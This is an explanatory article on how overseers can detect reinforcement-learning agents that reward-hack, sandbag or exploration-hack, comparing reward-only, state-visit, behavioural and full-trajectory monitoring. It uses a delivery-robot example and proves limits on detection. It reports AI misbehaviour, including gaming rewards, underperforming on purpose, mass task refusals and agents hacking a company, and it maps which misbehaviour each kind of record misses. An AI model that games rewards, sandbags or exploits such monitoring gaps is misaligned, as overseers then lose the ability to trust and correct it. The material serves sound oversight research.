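# Detecting misbehaving reinforcement-learning agents from reward, state visits, behaviour and full trajectories

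## What an overseer can observe about a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical score. Training then adjusts the agent so that it more often takes the actions that led to high scores. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, steer cars in traffic simulators and dose insulin for simulated patients. AI companies also use the method to train large language models, including models that write code and operate other software.

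The score rarely captures everything the designers want, so an agent can earn a high score in a way nobody intended. It can also score below its ability when someone tests it. The overseer is the person or system that must decide whether an agent is misbehaving. Overseers seldom see everything an agent does. They rely on a monitor, a procedure that turns observations into a suspicion score or an alarm. The monitor's access level is the set of signals it receives.

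### A delivery robot

A learning agent might be a robot that carries parcels from a mail room to offices on two floors. Its state at any moment consists of its position, its battery charge, and whether it holds a parcel. An action is one thing it can do next, such as moving a metre, lifting a parcel or waiting. The reward is a number the robot receives after each action. A scanner beside each office door reads parcel tags, and every reading earns the robot one point.

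An episode is one working shift. Its trajectory is the ordered record of its states, actions and rewards, and its return is the sum of those rewards. Many authors discount the return by multiplying a reward t steps into the episode by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The robot acts according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state. Early in training, the robot acts more or less at random. It works a batch of shifts, the training algorithm raises the probability of the actions that preceded high returns, and the cycle repeats many times.

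The same terms apply to a language-model agent. Its state is roughly the text it has received and written so far. Its actions are the words it writes next and its tool calls, which are requests to run a command, open a web page or edit a file.

### Four levels of access

At the first level the monitor sees only reward, perhaps just a total such as "17 points" for a whole shift. Leaderboard readers, engineers who watch only the training curve and some outside evaluators are in this position. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) develops a statistical test that works on a sequence of test scores, for evaluators who lack privileged access to things like the agent's internal weights. Rewards take little storage, since a million returns at eight bytes each fill eight megabytes, and one plot can display them. The drawback is that two models with similar pass rates may differ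 in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models.

The second level is state visitation, which is how often the agent is in each state, with the order thrown away. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) writes the count as N(s), the number of steps so far at which the state was s. The expected version is the occupancy measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it for pairs of a state and an action:

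μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ]

The term in braces equals 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the episodes the policy can produce, and the factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Summing over the actions gives the state occupancy, which is the kind of data a building manager would have with floor sensors but no link to the robot's software. For a floor of 400 tiles, the record is 400 counters, however long the robot runs. Counts are harder to use for language-model agents because a long text rarely recurs exactly, so nearly every count would be one or zero. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a second neural network, a discriminator, to estimate how far apart two policies' occupancy measures are.

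Behavioural features, the third level, are summary statistics of what the agent does, such as the share of steps the robot spends waiting or the number of times it lifts the same parcel. Companies that rent a model from its developer can usually compute these from their own logs. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives 31 counts, rates and indicators from the log of an agent that browses websites, including repeated actions, loops and execution errors. These need no further queries to the model, but a second set of 18 features, which measure how consistently the agent decides, requires asking it the same thing several times at each step. An observer of a physical agent may see little besides its actions. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (Enriquez Fernandez and Bird, 2026) trains a simulated aircraft's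 policy so that an observer can estimate the aircraft's state from its actions.

Features are easy to compute but difficult to choose. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute counted messages and tool calls in 6,390 attempts by nine models at cybersecurity tasks. One model had called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, and about 30% of its transcripts were about 800 messages long. These counts showed that something was wrong, but identifying the problem required the text of the long transcripts, where 95% of the model's messages were refusals to do the task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that tracking length or formatting helps against known weaknesses, but that addressing such artifacts one at a time is unsustainable.

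The fourth level is the full trajectory. For a language-model agent, this consists of the task instruction, the model's commentary, and its tool calls and their outputs. It also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before or between its actions, if the developer records it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) claims that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The other three kinds of record can be computed from a full trajectory that includes rewards, but they are not enough to reconstruct it.

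Developers routinely have full trajectories. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months. Outsiders generally need an invitation to see trajectories, and then have a large volume to review. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 agent attempts for about $40,000 and collected 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of model calls, or roughly 115,000 per attempt. They used a language model to help inspect the logs for four of their nine benchmarks.

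Reading trajectories by machine also costs money. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, paid $14.36 to generate 24 attempts at investment-banking tasks. One of the graders they tested rereads the whole trajectory for each of 2,464 grading criteria, and they stopped its run with a more expensive model early because of the cost. The largest cost is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR examined an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts and a large dump of messages. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and still had to rely on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

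### Kinds of misbehaviour

Reward hacking means earning high measured reward in a way that fails the intended task. The delivery robot could wave one parcel past the same scanner two hundred times and collect two hundred points. Researchers distinguish the proxy reward, which the training procedure measures, from the true reward, which the designers care about. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from a traffic simulator, where the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Larger models learned to stop the car on the on-ramp so that it never merged. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car never finished its trip.

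Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking formally by two conditions. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, so training an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward would not count as hacking. Second, optimising the proxy must leave the agent with less true reward than the base policy had, so mediocre performance alone does not qualify.

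Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A robot would be sandbagging if it slowed down only when an inspector's badge was in range. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) warns that rules based on capability tests would then rely on underestimates of ability.

An agent can also hold back during training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as strategically altering one's exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. Training can reinforce only what the agent sometimes does. If the robot never enters the lift, there is no shift in which the lift led to a high return, so the algorithm can't reinforce using it. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, compares the reward for each of several attempts at a task with their average. When all the attempts earn the same reward, every difference is zero and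 the rewards supply no learning signal.

The formal definition in *Exploration Hacking* requires that the agent almost never produces the desired trajectories on some part of the training tasks, despite having the latent ability to produce them. In the complete form, the reward curve stays flat, as it would if the task were too hard. In partial forms, the curve either levels off too low or rises all the way while the agent practises only the high-reward behaviours that fit its existing preferences. Sandbagging and exploration hacking are intentional by definition, though reward hacking need not be, and even a complete record may not be enough to establish intent.

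### Three questions for a monitor

An overseer who asks whether a particular episode is bad is judging one whole trajectory, and part of it may be blameless. A robot that cheats the scanner at the end of its shift may have delivered properly all morning. Pan, Shen and colleagues, who predict failed tasks rather than misbehaviour, had the same difficulty labelling their data. They mark a failing run as "on track" until the first critical error that the agent never corrects.

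To judge a policy rather than a single episode, a monitor can pool many episodes. If a policy cheats in 5% of shifts, the chance that it cheats at least once in 20 independent shifts is 64%. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built Polynomaly, a benchmark in which a detector receives a trusted policy and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. One author labelled each policy by its true reward relative to the others, and the team left out the ambiguous ones, which presumably makes the task easier than in practice.

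The remaining question is when in training the agent began to misbehave, and a detector's error on it is measured in training steps. *SimHack* (2026) models training as a shifting mixture of correct, hacking and other behaviour on each training prompt. With such a mixture, any date of onset depends on the threshold chosen. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants biases in an AI judge that hands out rewards, so that the reward can be computed with and without the bias. It dates the onset to the first step at which two smoothed signals both pass their thresholds. These signals are the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut. The paper repeats this for 12 pairs of thresholds and takes the most frequent result. In one run all 12 onsets fell between steps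 460 and 466, while in another they ranged from 301 to 443.

### AUROC and the detection rate

For the first two questions, most studies report how well suspicion scores separate misbehaving cases from honest ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random misbehaving case gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of misbehaving cases the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag a stated share of honest cases.

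Suppose a monitor gives three cheating shifts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest shifts the scores 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The cheating shift scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of one cheating and one honest shift, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. If the overseer tolerates a false alarm on one honest shift in four, a threshold of 0.4 catches all three cheating shifts. If the overseer tolerates no false alarms, the threshold must be above 0.8, and the monitor catches only one.

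With more data, the two measures can rank a pair of monitors in opposite orders. For example, the robot might work 1,000 honest shifts and 100 cheating ones. On 50 of the honest shifts, the lift broke down and the robot circled for hours. Monitor A ranks those 50 above every cheating shift and the other 950 below every cheating shift. Monitor B detects one trick. It ranks 60 of the cheating shifts above all the honest ones and scatters the other 40 at random among the honest ones.

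| | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Monitor B | 0.80 | about 60% | about 62% |

AUROC equals the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% contribute only a hundredth of that average, so a monitor that catches nothing there can still reach 0.99. But a busy overseer has to work in that range, because a false-alarm rate of 1% on ten million trajectories means about 100,000 false alarms. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in total, fewer than one per ten thousand trajectories. Small experiments cannot measure performance at false-alarm rates below 1%. Two of the five Polynomaly tasks contain only three acceptable policies each, so the lowest nonzero false-alarm rate that can be measured on them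 is one in three.

### Why the figures cannot simply be ranked

Studies also differ in what they try to detect. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as doing worse than a base policy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as reward hacking at a given training step when answers that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or when its rate of correct answers has fallen below half the original model's. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies models that other researchers trained to underperform unless a password appears, and calls this an imperfect proxy for strategic underperformance. A monitor that does well on these password-locked models may not detect a model that underperforms strategically.

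Monitors differ just as much in what they can compare the agent with. Polynomaly supplies a reference policy that people have accepted as well behaved, so a detector can check how that policy would have acted in each state the suspect agent reached. Wang and colleagues supply no such policy, but their detector can compare late answers with early ones from the same training run. An evaluator who has only test scores can make neither comparison. No published study appears to give monitors all four levels of access to the same agents, so a difference in AUROC between reward-based and full-trajectory detection usually reflects differences in agents, tasks and definitions as well as access.

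## How much each kind of observation can reveal in principle

Suppose a monitor knows exactly how a well-behaved agent and one particular misbehaving agent act. It receives a record x, which might be a return, a table of counts or a full trajectory, and must decide which of the two agents produced it. Most environments and policies are partly random, so each agent can produce many different records. Let P(x) be the probability that the well-behaved agent produces x, and Q(x) the probability that the misbehaving agent does. Statisticians call this a test between two simple hypotheses, and they know how well the best possible test performs. No monitor that receives the same kind of record can do better.

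### The best possible monitor

Besides raising false alarms, a monitor can miss, which means passing a record that the misbehaving agent produced. The likelihood-ratio test divides Q(x) by P(x) to find how many times more probable the record is under the misbehaving policy, and it flags the record when this ratio reaches a threshold. For example, an overseer might record only whether a delivery robot finishes its shift on time:

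| End of shift | Honest robot, P | Misbehaving robot, Q | Ratio Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Late | 8% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Very late | 2% | 15% | 7.5 |

With a threshold of 5, the monitor flags only the very late shifts. It catches 15% of the misbehaving robot's shifts and raises false alarms on 2% of the honest robot's. With a threshold of 1, it also flags the late shifts, which increases the detection rate to 40% and the false-alarm rate to 10%.

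Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that no other test on the same record can catch more without raising more false alarms. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a short proof of this Neyman-Pearson lemma. Let T(x) be 1 if the likelihood-ratio test flags x and 0 if it does not, let T′(x) be the same for any rival test, and let Δ be the threshold. For every possible record,

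(T(x) − T′(x)) · (Q(x) − Δ · P(x)) ≥ 0

because the likelihood-ratio test flags x exactly when the second bracket is zero or more. Adding this up over all records gives

detection rate of T − detection rate of T′ ≥ Δ · (false-alarm rate of T − false-alarm rate of T′)

If the rival test raises no more false alarms than the likelihood-ratio test, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the rival test cannot have a higher detection rate than the likelihood-ratio test.

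The lemma does not determine the threshold, which Neyman and Pearson left to the investigator. They compared the choice to asking whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. But since the likelihood ratio gives the best detection rate at each false-alarm rate, it also gives the highest AUROC achievable from the record.

An overseer who cares equally about both errors can use balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest cases the monitor passes. Its best possible value depends on the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. By Scheffé's theorem (*Kullback Liebler 1*, lecture slides, 2023), this distance is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all x. For the table above, it is ½ · (0.30 + 0.17 + 0.13) = 0.30.

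Tulsiani shows that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of the best test add up to 1 minus the total variation distance. The best balanced accuracy from one record is therefore

(1 + total variation distance) / 2

or 65% for the robot's finishing times, which the threshold of 1 achieves. If the distance is 0, the best monitor can only guess, and if it is 1, the best monitor never errs.

In practice, overseers seldom know Q. Neyman and Pearson showed that the best test against one alternative is often not the best against another. When an overseer checks whether the average of a normally distributed measurement has shifted, for example, the best test against an increase flags high values and the best test against a decrease flags low ones, so no single test is best against both. Similarly, a monitor that has to guard against several kinds of misbehaviour will usually fall short of the ceiling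 for each of them.

### What a summary loses

The other three kinds of record are summaries of the trajectory, with one exception for reward that is discussed below. By the data processing inequality, summarising a record can never increase the total variation distance. Any event in the summary, such as "at least eight visits to the station", is also a set of trajectories, so the largest difference in probability over events in the summary cannot exceed the largest difference over all sets of trajectories. The distance shrinks when a summary groups trajectories that are more probable under P with others that are more probable under Q, because the differences cancel.

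Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) study agents that learn by copying an expert. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, they prove the inequality for a family of measures of difference between distributions, including total variation distance. They show that two policies' trajectories differ at least as much as the state-action pairs at a randomly chosen step, and that the same holds for states alone. According to *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory*, the inequality also covers random processing, so adding noise to a record cannot make two policies easier to tell apart.

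Ke and colleagues also calculate how much a summary loses as the average difference that remains among trajectories with the same summary. They state this formula for the whole family, but their algebra splits the function of a product into a sum, which works for a logarithm but not for total variation distance. The formula therefore holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, but is not a reliable way to calculate the loss in balanced accuracy.

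Even a sensible summary can discard information that would help detect a change. Neyman and Pearson considered five measurements from a normal distribution with a known mean, and asked whether the spread had grown. The best test uses the squared distances from the known mean. Many people would instead use the sample variance, which measures distances from the average of the five measurements and so ignores how far that average lies from the known mean. Both tests had a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the standard deviation had doubled, the best test missed the change 42% of the time and the variance test missed it 49% of the time. When it had tripled, the miss rates were 11% and 17%.

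The data processing inequality applies to ideal monitors, which know both P and Q. A real monitor has to learn or guess what to look for, and may well do worse with a richer record.

### Which records determine which others

A trajectory determines the state-action counts, which are the undiscounted version of the occupancy measure for a single episode. These determine both the state counts and the action counts, but neither of those determines the other. For example, an overseer can't work out which buttons a robot pressed at a station from knowing only that it stopped there twice, or where the robot was from a list of the buttons it pressed.

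The access levels therefore form a partial order, meaning that only some pairs can be ranked. An ideal monitor with state-action counts does at least as well as one with only state counts or only action counts. Which of those two is more useful depends on the misbehaviour.

Return fits into this order only under a condition. If the reward depends on nothing but the current state and action, then the return of an episode is the sum of N(s, a) · R(s, a) over all pairs, where N(s, a) is the count and R(s, a) the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues write the version for long-run averages, in which the occupancy measure takes the place of the counts:

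J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

Here J is the discounted return of the policy π, multiplied by 1 − γ like the occupancy measure. If the reward also has a random part that depends only on the state and action, the counts determine the expected return but not the exact one. The extra randomness reveals nothing more about the policy, because the data processing inequality also holds for random processing.

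When the reward depends on something outside the recorded state, the return can reveal misbehaviour that is not visible in the state-visit counts. An ordered list of rewards also contains information about timing, which neither the total reward nor a table of plain counts includes. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* uses such a list, made up of test scores.

Behavioural features can be computed from any of these records. For example, the share of steps a robot spends waiting can be computed from its action counts. Whether it scanned a parcel before delivering it depends on the order of events, so this one yes-or-no feature can contain information missing from the full table of state-action counts.

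### Four ways for a delivery robot to misbehave

A smaller version of the delivery robot illustrates these relations. It starts each shift with a parcel and makes five stops: home, station, drop-off, station, home. At each stop it presses one button. It earns 1 point for pressing "deliver" at the drop-off and nothing for any other press. The company wants every parcel scanned before delivery, so the honest robot presses "scan" on its first visit to the station. On its second visit it has nothing left to scan, so it presses "pass". At home it presses "wait".

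Four other robots misbehave. The idler follows the same route, but in some shifts it presses "wait" at the drop-off and delivers nothing. The skipper presses "scan" and "pass" at home, where there is no scanner, and never goes to the station. The double-passer presses "pass" on both visits to the station. The late scanner presses "pass" on the first visit and scans on the second, after the parcel has gone. The table shows which records distinguish each of them from the honest robot.

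| Robot | Return | Location counts | Action counts | State-action counts | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idler | differs | same | differs | differs | differs |
| Skipper | same | differs | same | differs | differs |
| Double-passer | same | same | differs | differs | differs |
| Late scanner | same | same | same | same | differs |

An overseer with only floor sensors would catch the skipper but miss the double-passer, while one with only the button log would catch the double-passer but miss the skipper. Even together, the two separate records reveal less than state-action counts, which record how often each button was pressed in each place. For example, a robot that scans at home at the start of its shift and waits on its first visit to the station has the same location and action counts as the honest robot, but its state-action counts would include a scan at home.

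The late scanner's state-action counts match the honest robot's exactly: two waits at home, one scan and one pass at the station, and one delivery. A monitor that sees only these counts has a balanced accuracy of 50% however many shifts it observes, whereas one that sees the full trajectory reaches 100% after one shift. Unlike plain counts, the occupancy measure discounts later visits, so it retains some information about timing. With γ = 0.9 and the first stop at t = 0, the honest robot's scan counts for 0.9 and its pass for 0.73, while the late scanner's scan counts for 0.73 and its pass for 0.9.

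The overseer could also catch the late scanner by recording more about the state. If the state includes whether the parcel is on board, the state-action counts differ, because the honest robot scans at the station only when it is carrying a parcel and the late scanner scans there only when it isn't. Changing the reward would also work. If the company rewarded the robot only for parcels it had scanned before delivery, the late scanner's return would be zero, which would distinguish it from the honest robot even though the original state-action counts would not.

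Apart from the idler, each robot so far has behaved the same way every time, but real behaviour varies more. Suppose honest robots skip the station in 10% of shifts because a crowd blocks the corridor, and the misbehaving robot skips it in 30%. When they skip it, both kinds press the two buttons at home and deliver as usual. The total variation distance for one shift is 0.2, so the best balanced accuracy is 60%. The overseer achieves this by flagging any robot that skips the station, which gives a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 30%.

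With more shifts, the evidence accumulates. If the shifts are independent, each skip multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, and each visit to the station multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A normal approximation gives the number of shifts needed for 5% error on each side:

n ≈ [1.645 · (√(0.1 · 0.9) + √(0.3 · 0.7)) / 0.2]² ≈ 39

The overseer needs about 40 shifts. If it flags robots with eight or more skips in 40 shifts, the exact error rates are 4.2% for false alarms and 5.5% for misses. This is the likelihood-ratio test with a threshold of 1, since the ratio is about 2.1 at eight skips and 0.55 at seven. Tulsiani shows that the best test's error falls roughly exponentially with the number of independent samples. For skipping rates of 10% and 30%, about 20 more shifts are enough to halve that error.

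The return, however, is 1 in every shift for both kinds of robot. An overseer who sees only reward therefore compares two identical distributions, and their total variation distance stays at zero however many shifts the overseer observes. The same is true of the action counts. More episodes help only if the recorded data are distributed differently for the two kinds of robot.

### What the order of events adds

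A policy is stationary, or Markovian, if its action probabilities depend only on the current state. A history-dependent policy's action probabilities can also depend on earlier events. When the recorded state is just the robot's location, the honest robot's policy is history-dependent, because what it presses at the station depends on whether it has been there before.

An overseer can turn state-action occupancy into a policy by dividing how often the agent takes an action in a state by how often it is in that state:

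π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s)

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that if the agent's policy is stationary, this formula recovers it for every state the agent visits. They also prove that if the policy is history-dependent, the formula gives a different, stationary policy with exactly the same occupancy. For both the honest robot and the late scanner, plain counts give a policy of pressing "scan" half the time at the station and "pass" the other half, which neither robot follows.

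The theorem needs a technical condition that always holds when γ is below 1. It is also older than Laroche and colleagues suggest. They say the basic version appears in unpublished lecture notes and, as far as they know, had never been formally proved. But *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) attributes the result for discounted problems to Feinberg and Rothblum (2012) and Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre (1996). *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) also takes a version for problems that end, like the robot's shift, from Feinberg and Rothblum.

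Laroche and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an environment that has one state and two actions. One action loops back to the same state and the other ends the episode. A history-dependent policy might loop exactly three times and then stop. Without discounting, the stationary policy with the same occupancy loops with probability 3/4 at every step. Both policies loop three times on average, so an overseer cannot tell them apart from long-run average counts. But only 27 in 256 of the stationary policy's episodes contain exactly three loops, so an overseer who sees the length of a single episode can tell which policy produced it with a balanced accuracy of about 95%.

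This example also shows that counts for each episode can reveal more than an average. This matters for agents that are still learning, because their policies change from one episode to the next. Laroche and colleagues point out that data from a series of policies has the same occupancy as a policy that picks one of them at random at the start of each episode. By their theorem, a single stationary policy could also produce that occupancy. For example, a robot might never skip the station in the first half of training, then skip it in 20% of shifts in the second half. Its average counts would be the same as those of a robot that skips the station in 10% of shifts throughout. The overseer needs separate counts for different parts of the run to find out when the skipping began.

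For two stationary policies, by contrast, trajectories have no advantage over state-action counts. Equal occupancy means that the policies act alike in every state they visit, so they produce the same trajectories equally often. The claim holds for small samples as well as in the limit. Ke and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the agent's action and the probability of the next state. Both agents face the same environment, so everything except the action probabilities cancels in the likelihood ratio:

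Q(x) / P(x) = Π [π_Q(a | s) / π_P(a | s)]^N(s, a)

Π denotes the product over all state-action pairs. The result depends only on the counts N(s, a), so the best monitor using only these counts performs as well as the best monitor using full trajectories, even after one episode. The order of steps adds information only if the policy depends on history or the recorded state omits something that matters.

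If a language-model agent's state is all the text so far, that state contains the history. Every policy that works from this text is then stationary. State-action counts lose no information, because the table of counts has a separate cell for every possible text and is therefore just another way to write down the trajectory.

The distance between trajectories also has an upper limit. Ke and colleagues show that for two stationary policies it is at most the number of steps times the average distance between the policies' action choices in the states that one of them visits. If a suspect policy differs from a trusted reference policy by an average of 0.001 per step over 100-step episodes, the total variation distance between their trajectories is at most 0.1, so no monitor can exceed 55% balanced accuracy from one episode. Calculating this limit requires a reference policy that the overseer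 can query, like the ones in Polynomaly.

### The cost of a richer record

A monitor that knows both P and Q loses nothing by receiving a more detailed record. An overseer who knows only P has a harder problem, which statisticians call identity testing: deciding whether the samples came from P or from any distribution at least a distance ε away from it. The answer depends on k, the number of cells in the histogram. According to *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015), which credits earlier work from 2014 with the proof, the test needs on the order of

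√k / ε²

independent samples. A constant multiplies this expression, but apart from the constant no method can do better in the worst case.

Setting the constant to 1 gives rough sample sizes. For a floor of 400 tiles and ε = 0.1, the overseer needs about 2,000 independent samples of the robot's location. If there are five buttons and the overseer records both location and button, the histogram has 2,000 cells and the test needs about 4,500 samples. Full trajectories require far more data. A robot that makes 50 moves, choosing among four options each time, has about 10³⁰ possible sequences, so the test needs roughly 10¹⁷ episodes. Ke and colleagues compare state-action distributions for a related reason, since the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length.

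A richer record usually increases both the distance ε and the number of cells k. The required sample size grows with the square root of k but falls with the square of ε, so a record that doubles the distance can have 16 times as many cells without requiring more samples. The choice of summary can matter more than either. For the late scanner, a record of only whether it scanned before it delivered has two cells and a distance of 1, but an overseer has to think of checking this first.

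Demanding more certainty is comparatively cheap. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) finds that for an error probability of δ the number of samples is on the order of

(√(k · log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

For the 400 tiles, reducing the error probability from 5% to 0.1% takes about 1.6 times as many samples. Repeating a less reliable test and taking a majority vote would take about 2.3 times as many.

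Usually the overseer does not know P exactly either, and has only a sample of honest behaviour. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) describes a test that uses on the order of

max(k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3), √k / ε²)

samples from each of the two distributions. With the constants again set to 1 and ε = 0.1, not knowing P makes no difference to the order of magnitude for histograms of up to about 10,000 cells. For a million cells, the requirement rises from 100,000 samples of the suspect agent to about 215,000 samples of each.

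These formulas all assume independent samples, but the steps within an episode are not independent. If a robot stands on one tile for an hour and a sensor records its position every second, the 3,600 readings provide little more information than one. Separate episodes are closer to independent if the policy stays fixed and the environment resets between them.

*Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin, 2017) began the study of testing whether a single trajectory came from a known Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. An agent with a stationary policy produces such a chain, so an overseer with a single long record faces this problem. The tester cannot choose the starting state or restart the process, and the results cover only symmetric chains, in which moving from one state to another is as likely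 as moving back. The method depends on the hitting time, the number of steps the chain typically takes to reach a given state. *Testing Markov Chains without Hitting* (2019) removes this dependence by splitting the states into groups and showing that the chain does not spend too much time in the uninformative ones.

Rarely visited states make the problem harder for chains in general. *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (2019) discusses a simple baseline, which is to learn the whole chain and compare it with the known one. Apart from constants and logarithms, this requires a record of

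(1/π*) · max(d/ε², t_mix)

steps, where d is the number of states and π* is the share of time the chain spends in its rarest state. The mixing time t_mix is roughly how long the chain takes to forget where it started. If a robot visits 400 tiles equally often and mixes quickly, the formula gives 16 million steps for ε = 0.1. If it spends only one step in 100,000 on its rarest tile, the figure is 4 billion.

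The paper's own method tests the moves out of each state separately, without learning the chain, and accepts the chain only if every state passes. Selecting records by how often they visit a state complicates this, because it makes the remaining steps depend on one another in new ways. *Identity testing of reversible Markov chains* (2021) describes the sample size needed for Markov chains as far from settled, unlike the one for independent samples. An overseer with one long record therefore has no general formula as precise as √k/ε² for deciding whether the record is long enough.

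## What even a complete record cannot show

An overseer can know exactly which policy an agent follows and still not know which of its actions are wrong. For example, the delivery robot's log might show every movement it made and every parcel it left at office 12. If nobody recorded their addresses, the log doesn't show whether the parcels belonged there.

### Errors that the checker accepts

AI companies train language models on mathematics and programming using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An automatic checker gives a response a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The checker might compare the answer with a known solution or run the model's code on tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies how an imperfect checker affects this training.

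They call a response an accepted error, or hack, if the checker rewards it even though it fails the task. Code that passes every test but breaks on an input the tests don't cover is an accepted error, even if the bug is unintentional. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking differently, by comparing the performance of whole policies.

Let R(x, y) be the checker's reward for response y to prompt x, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. Moya and colleagues assume that the checker accepts every correct response, so c is never larger than R. A labelling marks every possible response as correct or incorrect in a way that fits this rule. Every rejected response is therefore incorrect, while an accepted response could be either.

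The monitor in their analysis receives every prompt, response and reward. It also receives the model's parameters, the probabilities the model gives to its responses, and the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the parameters). This is more than a full trajectory contains. The monitor lacks only information about correctness beyond what the checker's rewards provide.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with response A 60% of the time and response B 40% of the time, and the checker accepts both. Three of the possible labellings are:

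| Labelling | Response A | Response B | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | correct | correct | 0% |
| Only A correct | correct | wrong | 40% |
| Only B correct | wrong | correct | 60% |

Moya and colleagues prove that the monitor can't detect whether there are any accepted errors. They compare two training runs that start from the same parameters and make the same random choices. Both responses are correct in one run, and only A is correct in the other. At each step, the training program picks a prompt, the model samples a response, the checker returns a reward, and the program updates the parameters. None of this depends on which responses are correct, so if the two records match up to one step, they also match after the next. By induction, they match throughout.

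A monitor that works from the record must therefore do the same thing in both runs. An alarm would be false in the run where both responses are correct, and silence would miss the errors in the run where only A is correct. Averaged over the random choices, the record has the same distribution under both labellings, so the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. The total variation distance between the two distributions is zero and the best balanced accuracy is 50%, however long training continues.

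Telling the monitor that errors exist doesn't help it find them. For any labelling c₁ that contains both correct responses and accepted errors, Moya and colleagues construct an opposite labelling:

c₂(x, y) = R(x, y) − c₁(x, y)

This leaves the labels of rejected responses unchanged and reverses the label of every accepted response. In the example, it turns "only A correct" into "only B correct". Both labellings contain errors and produce the same record, so the monitor gives the same verdict on A under each. That verdict is wrong under exactly one of them. The monitor's error probabilities under the two labellings therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Tossing a coin gives an error probability of 1/2 under each, while always trusting A gives 0 under one and 1 under the other.

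The same reversal prevents a developer from reliably training the errors away using only this record. An update that makes B rarer and A more common improves the model if only A is correct and harms it if only B is correct. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy. Moya and colleagues show that this limits how much the probability of accepted errors can change:

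|p_H − p_H,ref| ≤ √(K/2)

Here p_H is the trained model's probability of producing an accepted error, p_H,ref is the reference policy's, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. If the reference policy makes accepted errors 1% of the time and K is 0.02, the trained model makes them at most 11% of the time. But the penalty doesn't control whether the rate rises or falls, and the overseer can't learn the reference policy's 1% rate from the checker.

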